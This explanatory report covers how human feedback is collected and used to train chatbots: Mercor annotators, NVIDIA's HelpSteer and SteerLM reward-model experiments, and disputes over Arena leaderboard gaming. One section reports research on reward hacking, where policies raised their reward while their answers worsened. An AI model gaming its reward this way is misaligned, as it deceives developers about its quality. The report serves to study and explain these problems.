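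*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) follows a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who took a job through Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. Several hundred people on her project invented requests a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

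According to the same report, labs began to pay for this work because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still not reliable enough. Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. Advertising copy has no such test, so the labs paid professionals to write one.

A rubric can be good value, even though it takes longer to produce than a comparison. Suppose a rubric takes four hours at $45 an hour, while a comparison takes three annotators 15 minutes each at the same rate. The rubric costs $180 and the comparison about $34, but the developer can use the rubric to check every answer the model gives to that prompt during training. The comparison directly covers only two answers, although a reward model may generalise from it.

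Rubrics have not replaced ratings, however. Mercor paused Katya's project after two days and then cancelled it. In her next job, she judged real conversations on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Futurism mentions a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. In askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes grading a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 and justifying each grade. Felicis argues that basic feedback brings diminishing returns but concedes that it is still a big part of the market. No vendor publishes its sales by product, so the size of the shift is unknown.

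### Pay and working conditions

Most public information about pay gives hourly rates rather than the price of a judgement. For HelpSteer3, Scale set pay by project, expertise and local living costs, and Translated promised its active annotators at least the local minimum wage. NVIDIA published no amounts for either vendor. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor's site was for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more, but she applied only weeks later, after a separate invitation.

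Advertised pay varies widely between vendors. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared the median rates that vendors advertised for jobs open to US residents. For work in law, medicine and finance, these ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. In a typical category, the best-paying vendor offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The job board has a commercial interest in attracting applicants, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn.

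Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. If both figures describe the same period, each person earns an average of about $470 a week, or ten hours' pay at $45 an hour. Some work much more, such as the laid-off motoring journalist in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), who spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles. Mercor requires software that tracks contractors' time, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to write their critiques. This is a particular risk for written feedback because it takes people much longer than a click, while a chatbot can produce it in seconds.

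Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that a lawsuit filed in Texas in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors rather than employees to avoid payroll taxes and benefits.

Short contracts may also affect the quality of the feedback. Agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators improved while Scale and NVIDIA were working through unclear cases together, and a project that ends after a few days leaves little time for that. Rubrics can also hide disagreement that would appear in the raw data if several people compared the same two answers. If one expert writes the rubric for a prompt, the buyer has to pay a second expert to find out what they would have included.

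## NVIDIA's HelpSteer experiments: five ratings, one preference or written reasons

NVIDIA collected ratings, preferences and written reasons for the same pairs of answers, so its researchers could train reward models on each kind of feedback and compare the results. Their study, published in October 2024, is the closest public comparison of these formats. A year earlier, NVIDIA had tried to avoid a single score by letting users set the qualities they wanted in an answer.

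### SteerLM: qualities as settings

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that RLHF fixes a model's values during training, so users can't change them afterwards. They proposed a model that takes the desired qualities as part of its input. They used seven attributes from Open Assistant, a public dataset of crowdsourced conversations and ratings: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Each had a value from 0 to 9.

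1. They trained a model to predict the seven ratings of any answer.
2. They used it to label more data, including Anthropic's comparisons, which had no such ratings.
3. They trained a language model to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's ratings.
4. They asked this model for answers of the highest quality, predicted the ratings those answers deserved, and trained the model again on the results.

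This process needs no reinforcement learning and never combines the ratings. The model can also learn from bad answers, because they are labelled with low ratings.

Changing the settings affected the responses, though only modestly for toxicity. On 100 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, raising toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average score on the Perspective detector from 0.063 to 0.104. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. With humour at 9, SteerLM told a joke on request, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

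On 80 test questions, GPT-4 scored the largest SteerLM model about 4% higher than ChatGPT 3.5. Twelve volunteers also ranked it above ChatGPT, but the margins of error overlapped. The SteerLM model's answers were 60% longer, which may have raised its score from GPT-4.

Most of the improvement came from adding the ratings to the training data, which raised the model's score from 79.7% of ChatGPT's to 96.2%. Dong and colleagues credit the quality rating in particular, but their breakdown doesn't separate it from the other six. They ran the tests with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and everything else set to 0. The results therefore show that SteerLM could produce good answers at one setting, but give little evidence of how useful the other settings were.

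Users could set verbosity only after NVIDIA collected the first HelpSteer dataset, which included ratings for it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new version of the model on nine attributes from HelpSteer and Open Assistant combined.

### Making the model obey its settings

SteerLM learned which answers tend to go with which ratings, but nothing in its training checked that a new answer matched the requested ones. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues addressed this with SteerLM 2.0, based on Bayes' rule:

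P(answer given prompt and ratings) ∝ P(ratings given prompt and answer) × P(answer given prompt)

Suppose a model gives a long answer 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and a user asks for a verbosity of 1. The long answer has a 5% chance of receiving that rating, and the short one has an 80% chance. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.045 for the long answer and 0.08 for the short one, so the model should choose the short answer 64% of the time (0.08 out of a total of 0.125). SteerLM 2.0 sampled ten answers to each prompt, used a reward model to calculate such targets, and trained the policy towards them.

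At NVIDIA's default settings, SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, ahead of PPO at 8.13 and repeated rounds of DPO at 8.09. DPO did better on Arena-Hard and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and PPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the ratings separate was therefore competitive but had no general advantage.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model, while DPO stayed close. That version differed from NVIDIA's in several ways, so NVIDIA's original may not have the same problem.

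For DPO and PPO, NVIDIA had to turn the ratings into one number:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity had zero weight. The researchers chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones in RewardBench, a public benchmark. The reduction to a single score therefore happened at point 4, the combined reward.

### The designs NVIDIA compared

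In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues started every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They tested three basic designs.

The ratings model takes one answer and predicts its ratings from 0 to 4. The loss is the squared error, so predicting 2.6 for an answer that annotators rated 3 adds 0.16 to the loss. One version predicts all five HelpSteer attributes, and another predicts only helpfulness.

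**Preferences.** The model gives each answer one score, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers tried the ordinary loss, Meta's margin, and a new version that multiplies the loss by preference strength:

loss = −m × ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

The model trained on written reasons reads both answers together, writes a comparison and ends with a verdict. It learns to predict each next word of the annotators' explanations, using the usual loss for language models.

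The two ways of using preference strength treat mistakes differently. These are the losses for a pair marked "much better":

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Ordinary loss | Margin | Multiplied by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

Multiplying the loss concentrates training on serious mistakes, which the margin does not do. Wang and colleagues add that multiplying should also be less sensitive to annotation errors, since annotators are more likely to choose the wrong response when the difference is slight.

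Preference training used less data than ratings training. NVIDIA excluded near-ties from the preference data, leaving 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 answers. The ratings models could use about 20,300 answers because a rating is informative even if the other answer in the pair is equally good.

### Results on RewardBench

The overall score is the average accuracy on four categories. Chat-Hard, which tests whether models can tell a good answer from a very good one, is the category closest to NVIDIA's training data.

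| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Five ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Preferences, multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness first, then preferences multiplied by strength | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| The same model, extrapolated | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Written reasons | 88.1 | 82.2 |
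| Bare verdict on both answers | 90.0 | 80.0 |

With 2,985 test items, the overall scores have a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between five ratings and helpfulness alone is too small to mean much. But the five-rating model had an advantage because the researchers tuned its weights on RewardBench itself. They tried weights from −1 to 1 for each attribute, in steps of 0.1, and picked the best of about four million possible combinations. If the four extra ratings contained much useful information about which answer was better, that model should have scored higher.

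Separate ratings could add little because helpfulness and correctness ratings were almost interchangeable and most answers were coherent. The researchers used a language model to classify the annotators' written reasons. It labeled 77.5% as discussing helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, but only 8.0% complexity. Separate ratings could be more valuable on a dataset where the qualities conflict more.

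Multiplying the loss by preference strength helped, but using the strength as a margin did not. This supports Meta's decision to drop its margin but suggests that the strength ratings were still useful. NVIDIA's dataset was far smaller than Meta's, so we can't tell from this result whether the benefit would hold at Meta's scale.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and preferences work about equally well if the loss uses all the information in them. The two were also complementary, since the best model first learned to predict helpfulness ratings and then trained on preferences. When the researchers derived the preferences from the existing ratings instead of collecting them separately, the average score fell from 93.7 to 92.9, so asking annotators to compare answers they had already rated added a little information.

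The researchers made the last step to 94.1 without new feedback. They used a technique called ExPO, which took the change in the model's weights during preference training and extended it by about half.

NVIDIA's researchers also tested their filter for disagreement. Keeping the comparisons on which annotators differed widely lowered the best RewardBench score without extrapolation from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotators' marks instead of the closest three lowered it further to 92.3. This is some evidence that the filter removed noise. But each RewardBench item has one official winner, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model has learned where people reasonably disagree.

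### Why the written reasons did worse

Unlike the preference models, the written-reasons model learned from explanations and had to judge both answers at once. The fairest comparison is with the model that also read both answers but learned only to name the winner. It scored 90.0, or 1.9 points more. Training on a one-sentence verdict without the longer explanation gave 88.4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. The training loss may be part of the reason. A 100-word explanation contains far more words to predict than the verdict, so most of the training goes into imitating how annotators write. A model can improve at this without improving at picking the better answer.

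Written reasons scored higher than the preference alone on Chat-Hard, 82.2 to 80.0, but that category has only a few hundred items, so the gain could be due to chance. They fell furthest behind on mathematics and coding, 84.9 to 90.9. The annotators had explained their choices on general questions, and those explanations may not have carried over to code.

Using up to three annotators' explanations per comparison instead of one also raised the overall score, from 86.1 to 88.1, with almost all of the gain on Chat-Hard. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 comparisons with free-form explanations, and that a larger dataset, other subjects or more structured guidance could change the conclusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this way of training on this dataset, but much weaker evidence against written feedback in general.

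### The case for one output

NVIDIA gave practical reasons for preferring a single output to five. Five predictions can conflict, and developers have to choose weights to combine them into a reward. A model that predicts only helpfulness avoids both problems, but annotators still make trade-offs when they decide how helpful an answer is. The reduction therefore moves from point 4 to point 1, the annotator's judgement.

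Computation is a separate argument against written reasons, but not against five ratings. Predicting five ratings takes about as much computation as predicting one score or generating one token. Writing a comparison can take hundreds of tokens, and the extra computation accumulates quickly during reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues still saw uses for the other designs. Ratings have a fixed meaning, so developers can discard every answer rated below, say, 3 for helpfulness. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and the best model's ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. They recommended that people reviewing answers by hand use the model that explains its choices.

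NVIDIA used its best reward model to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chatbot it then released. Training with an algorithm called REINFORCE raised the chatbot's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, above the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time. Training with PPO and the same reward model reached only 58.6, so the choice of algorithm could make a large difference even when the feedback stayed the same.

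The benchmark behind the comparison, RewardBench, is also outdated. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published in May 2025, Wang and colleagues called it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Scores had passed 95%, and some items contained clues to the correct answer. In mathematics, correct answers put the result in one format and wrong answers in another. Differences of one or two points between NVIDIA's 2024 models may partly reflect how well they picked up such clues.

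### Attribute ratings and reward hacking

RewardBench uses fixed answers, so it can't measure how well a reward model resists reward hacking during training. Separate ratings may help more there.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained small policies against several reward models, using prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. They scored the results with a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's reward could rise while its answers got worse. Averaging the ordinary score with scores for HelpSteer2's five attributes often reduced this problem. But when the scores were used only to pick the best of many answers, the combination did worse than the ordinary score alone, because the attribute model was weak.

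Their solution was to train one network with two outputs, a Bradley–Terry score and a set of attribute ratings:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + squared error of the ratings

The model computes the single score and the five ratings from the same internal representation of the answer, so learning to predict the ratings also changes the single score. In tests on unfamiliar prompts, the policy improved steadily when this model supplied the reward. The single score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings. A company could therefore train on five ratings, use only the single score during reinforcement learning, and still get much of the benefit.

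For this experiment, the researchers used only HelpSteer2 answers already in the preference data, so the benefit came from the ratings, not extra text. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high single score guarantees a minimum average rating. An individual attribute can still have a low rating if high ratings for others compensate for it.

Joint training also improved the ratings, raising their RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Preference comparisons are easier to collect in large numbers and can make up for a shortage of detailed ratings.

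The evidence is limited because the policies had only 2 billion parameters and no people judged their answers. With a larger reward model, the ordinary version also showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave better results. The experiments suggest that detailed ratings make a reward model harder to exploit, but they don't show how much this would help a leading lab with far more data.

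### From written comments to yes/no principles

In September 2025, NVIDIA returned to written feedback with a method called reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with up to three annotators' comments on each answer in about 40,800 pairs. They turned these comments into principles that an answer either satisfies or doesn't, such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no", instead of training a reward model to write such comments.

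1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, read each comment and listed the principles, quoting the passage that supported each one.
2. Software removed principles whose quotations did not match the comment.
3. The researchers dropped general helpfulness and anything the answer satisfied only partially.
4. They kept a principle only if every other annotator had mentioned something similar. A second language model measured the similarity, so "correctness" could match "accuracy of information".

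The first step produced about 1.2 million principles, and about 100,000 remained at the end. The last filter removed by far the most. If only one of three annotators mentions a serious fault, such as a missing safety warning, the filter discards that observation, even though the other two may have overlooked the fault rather than disagreed about it.

The strict filter still gave the best results. It left the researchers with 33,000 training examples after they merged the annotators' matching principles. Scores on both benchmarks were lower with a looser filter, which kept 95,000 examples, and with an even stricter one, which kept 11,000. When three volunteers checked the data, a majority agreed with the extracted principle and its yes/no answer 88.9% of the time.

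The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and one principle, then predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is

ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

A 90% probability of "yes" gives a reward of 2.2, and a 50% probability gives 0. Scoring this way requires generating only one token, so it avoids the main computational burden of the 2024 model, which wrote out its reasons. The researchers also trained a version that reasons before answering, which is about 100 times slower.

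NVIDIA tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly measure whether a model can identify correct answers, and on PrincipleBench, which it built from the yes/no boxes its annotators had ticked. NVIDIA trained the Bradley–Terry model on preferences for the same prompts and answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
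| Trained on yes/no helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| Trained on many principles, tested with "accuracy" only | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Trained on many principles, tested with a suitable one | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The fast principle model beat the Bradley–Terry model on all three tests. Part of its lead came from the researchers giving it a suitable principle for each category, which the Bradley–Terry model couldn't use. When they used accuracy as the principle for every category, the lead shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Being able to choose the principle is a benefit of the method, but a company would have to choose well for millions of different requests.

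The principle model's gains on RM-Bench were largest on the hard items, where the wrong answer looks more polished than the right one. It got 80.5% of them right, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. On the easy items, where the right answer also looks more polished, the Bradley–Terry model did better, 89.2% to 85.5%. This suggests that telling a reward model which quality to judge keeps it from relying on appearance.

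Reasoning improved results on correctness but worsened them on PrincipleBench. The researchers think models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness when the question is about something else, such as clarity or repetition.

They then used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B, an open chatbot from Alibaba. Its score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. On WildBench, another general test, it rose from 67.6 to 70.3, while Bradley–Terry training made no real difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because the Bradley–Terry model also didn't reason before scoring. The gains are still the best result NVIDIA has published for training a chatbot with written feedback.

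Each answer still gets one number, which measures only how well it satisfies the single principle attached to its training prompt. Nobody sets explicit weights for clarity and accuracy, but a principle that appears in more of the training data has more influence on the policy. The trade-off therefore depends partly on what annotators happened to comment on and agree about.

### Letting users choose the trade-off

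Some researchers keep the objectives separate until somebody uses the model, as SteerLM did. *Conditioned Language Policy* (2024) describes a framework for training one model that can strike different balances between conflicting goals, such as creativity and safety, without storing a separate model for each.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts the weights into the prompt in ordinary language, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, its method, MAESTRO, draws different weights for different prompts and rewards the policy with the matching weighted sum. MAESTRO still scalarises the rewards at every step, but the policy learns to respond to many sets of weights instead of one.

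Choosing which weights to train on is difficult. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked fairly well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights for which the current policy receives the lowest reward.

In one example, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

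Training MAESTRO took 8.95 hours on one graphics processor. Training a separate model for each of eleven sets of weights took 101.94 hours, and the fastest of the other methods took 18.53. MAESTRO matched or beat the separate models on most tasks. It also responded to weights for a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on when the researchers changed only the instruction.

These experiments used Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, with two or three objectives, and scored its answers with automatic reward models. A commercial chatbot has many more goals, and each one needs a reliable reward. Beyond training, a lab would also have to explain the settings to users, who may not know what "20% helpful" will do to an answer.

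Settings can also undermine safety, because someone who can set harmlessness to 0 or toxicity to 9 can ask for the behaviour a company wants to prevent. Dong and colleagues recognised this risk and suggested letting only users with an acceptable reason adjust some attributes. A company that follows this advice might let users change length or humour but set the safety attributes itself.

NVIDIA's model card for Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat, from late 2023, says users can control the creativity, complexity and verbosity of the model's answers. The company released the weights publicly and hosted a free trial of up to 10,000 API requests in 30 days. It also used SteerLM internally to vary the style of some answers it sent to annotators for HelpSteer2.

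That trial was a public deployment, but it is weak evidence of lasting commercial use. NVIDIA promoted SteerLM to developers as a simpler way to customise models, and its software manual still covered SteerLM 2.0 in version 25.02. But NVIDIA also told developers in its documentation that RLHF was "still responsible for most state-of-the-art chat models", and it used a single score for its own 2024 Nemotron chatbot. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) used a SteerLM-style list of attributes as a baseline for a newer method, so researchers are still working on the idea.

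## Arena: a public ranking built from votes between two answers

Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which NVIDIA's 2024 chatbot beat GPT-4o, takes its prompts from a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. A model's place in its ranking is the best-known single figure a lab could use at point 5, the launch decision.

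### From votes to points

A user types a prompt and reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The user then votes for one or declares a tie, so most of the reduction happens at point 1, the user's judgement.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as labs do when they train reward models, but it gives one score to each model instead of each answer. It also stretches the scale so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

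P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap in points / 400))

A model that leads by 10 points should win 51.4% of the votes that aren't ties, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64.0%. If two models were compared only with each other, it would take roughly 4,600 votes to distinguish a 10-point lead from no lead, but only about 50 for a 100-point lead.

Each score therefore has an error range. In the overall text ranking for the first week of September 2026, which 凤凰网 published, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 ± 5 points and Muse Spark 1.1 was tenth with 1492 ± 5. By the formula, users would prefer the first model to the tenth about 52% of the time.

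Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold if its true score were at one end of its error range and its rivals' true scores were at the opposite end of theirs. When Claude Fable 5.1 had just entered in third place, with 1504 ± 11 points from 2,906 votes, its rank spread ran from first to tenth or lower. People still usually quote the rank. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), from the large bank MUFG, charts which company held first place over three years, though it notes that the gaps in the top ten are often statistically insignificant.

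A model's single score also depends on what users ask. Suppose model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If 80% of prompts are of the first kind, B wins 76% of the votes and leads by about 200 points. If only 20% are of the first kind, B wins 34% and trails by about 115 points.

Arena's mix of prompts changes over time. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The scores of retired models are still based on the older mix. The number of votes per model also varies. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes tests in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of the voting data and checked them against the rest. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons.

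### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. A note in the announcement said Meta had optimised this version for conversation. It was different from the version developers could download.

Within days, LMArena said Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from companies, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model tuned for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said style and tone had been an important factor in the votes. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

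LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. The drop from second place roughly indicates how much a company could gain by tuning a model for these voters, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and Meta had 16 more on a separate ranking for models that read images. No academic lab had any. The researchers found the private variants by collecting about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and tracing the anonymous models to their makers. Their full analysis covered about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 companies and institutions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete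 on the ranking. They had begun to investigate after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

LMArena published results only for models that it had made public. A company could therefore test many variants and release only the one with the highest score. This inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good, because each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the company picks the luckiest.

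The size of the effect depends on the number of variants and the standard error, which is about half the figure after the ± sign. Taking ± 11 as typical of a new model with about 2,900 votes, and assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score would be too high by the following amounts on average:

| Equally good variants tested | In standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
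| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

This agrees well with LMArena's own estimate of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, given in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena added that the gain disappears as new users vote on the released model. An 11-point gain raises the expected win rate by less than 2 percentage points, but it would have moved the tenth model up to fourth on the September 2026 ranking.

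Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent figures. In their summary, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their description of the same simulation, testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ, which is true of any such simulation.

Real variants differ, however, and their differences matter more than luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The top-scoring variant would then score about 40 points above the average, and only about 3 of those points would come from luck. New votes would not remove the rest of the advantage, because users do prefer that variant. LMArena argued that such a result is legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That argument holds only if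 the answers users prefer after one reading are also better in other respects, and the Maverick episode is a reason to doubt that they are.

In a trial on the live site, the researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' error ranges overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from this noise.

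### What LMArena changed

LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It announced three changes:

- The written policy would say explicitly that everyone may test several variants before release.
- The site would mark which models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in contests, against 47 on the official list.
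- If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Until then, votes from before the release had counted towards the 2,000 needed for a place on the ranking.

The third rule deals with luck, but a company that tests exactly ten variants avoids the label, and by the arithmetic above its score could still start about 10 points too high. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a limit of, say, three variants at a time and publication of every score, but LMArena adopted neither in its reply.

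### Who receives the prompts and votes

A company that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt users send to that model, so a company with more models in more contests collects more data. Singh and colleagues estimated from the share of contests that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

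The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models. LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the downloadable ones brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, so most of the gap came from different definitions of "open".

To find out how useful the data might be, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena contests. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

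| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, with no improvement in general knowledge. Repeated prompts may partly explain this, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

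LMArena objected that the test used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it didn't show how people would have voted. Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard results have a 98.6% correlation with the live ranking. But that correlation was measured on models whose makers mostly hadn't trained on such data, and it could weaken once they did. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on the site.

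### Watching, choosing and training

Critics of the ranking often merge three claims about how labs use it, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

**Labs clearly watch the ranking.** Meta quoted its score in a major launch, and by April 2025 the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to Arena (2026). Investors watch it too. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

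There is less evidence that labs use the scores to choose between models, but Meta would have had little reason to test 27 variants if it ignored the results. LMArena said that it helps companies identify their best models, and The Next Web (2026) reported that labs refer to the rankings before releases and product decisions. In Singh and colleagues' plausible account, developers often end up with several candidates that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks, so a clear lead on the ranking can decide which one they choose.

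No lab has published how much weight the score carried in a launch decision, though. Google tested an image model on the site under the codename Nano Banana before releasing it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but it could have done so for publicity or to find faults. The Maverick episode even counts against the strong form of the claim, because Meta gave developers a different version from the one that had earned the high score.

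The third claim, that labs train on the votes, has the least public evidence for commercial chatbots. Labs could do so, since LMArena has released large collections of votes, including one of about 140,000, and its policy lets companies request a fifth of the data involving their own models, along with users' preferences. Singh and colleagues consider it likely that companies use the data they receive, but they infer this from the incentives. Their experiment used supervised training, so it didn't test a reward fitted to votes. A lab could also gain from the prompts alone, for instance by writing similar ones or adjusting how much of its training data covers each subject.

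For image generators, there is direct evidence that training on Arena's votes can raise a model's place in Arena's ranking, at least when Arena does the training. In October 2026, Arena's own researchers described training on 5 million of its votes, combining a reward based on votes with rewards based on explicit criteria (Arena, 2026). The method lifted FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image ranking and took Ideogram 4 past every open-source model listed there.

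### Correcting the votes

In August 2024, Arena introduced a correction for style, which it later made the default. The correction adds to the Bradley–Terry formula the differences between the two answers in length and in features such as the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The fit estimates how much each difference affects the votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. Suppose a model that writes long answers beats one that writes short answers 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points. If the fit attributes 60 of those points to length, the corrected lead is 40 points.

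Arena found that length mattered far more than formatting. The correction reduces the advantage of padding answers, but it covers only features that someone has thought of and can count, which leaves out charm and flattery. It also can't fully separate padding from useful detail, because longer answers sometimes win by including more of what the user needed.

Arena has since used the same method to correct for other distortions. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

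Factual errors are harder to correct for than style, because users often don't notice them. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that uses the accuracy of answers as well as the votes. This adds information that voters didn't supply, whereas the style correction only reinterprets their votes.

### From one ranking to many

Arena also divides its votes by subject, giving each model separate scores for coding, mathematics, different languages and expert questions. It has further rankings for images, video and web development. In the September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5 was first overall, third for code and eighth for building web pages. Arena also sells a service called Max, which sends each prompt to the model likely to answer it best, based on Arena's votes.

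A developer can use these categories to see where a model is weak, but not why. Each category has a single score fitted to votes on a narrower set of prompts, so a user who disliked an answer's tone still casts the same vote as one who spotted a mistake.

The agent rankings go further. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In June 2026, Arena began to rank agents by what happens while people work with them, instead of by votes between two answers. It started with five signals:

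| Signal | What Arena records |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval |
| Praise and complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

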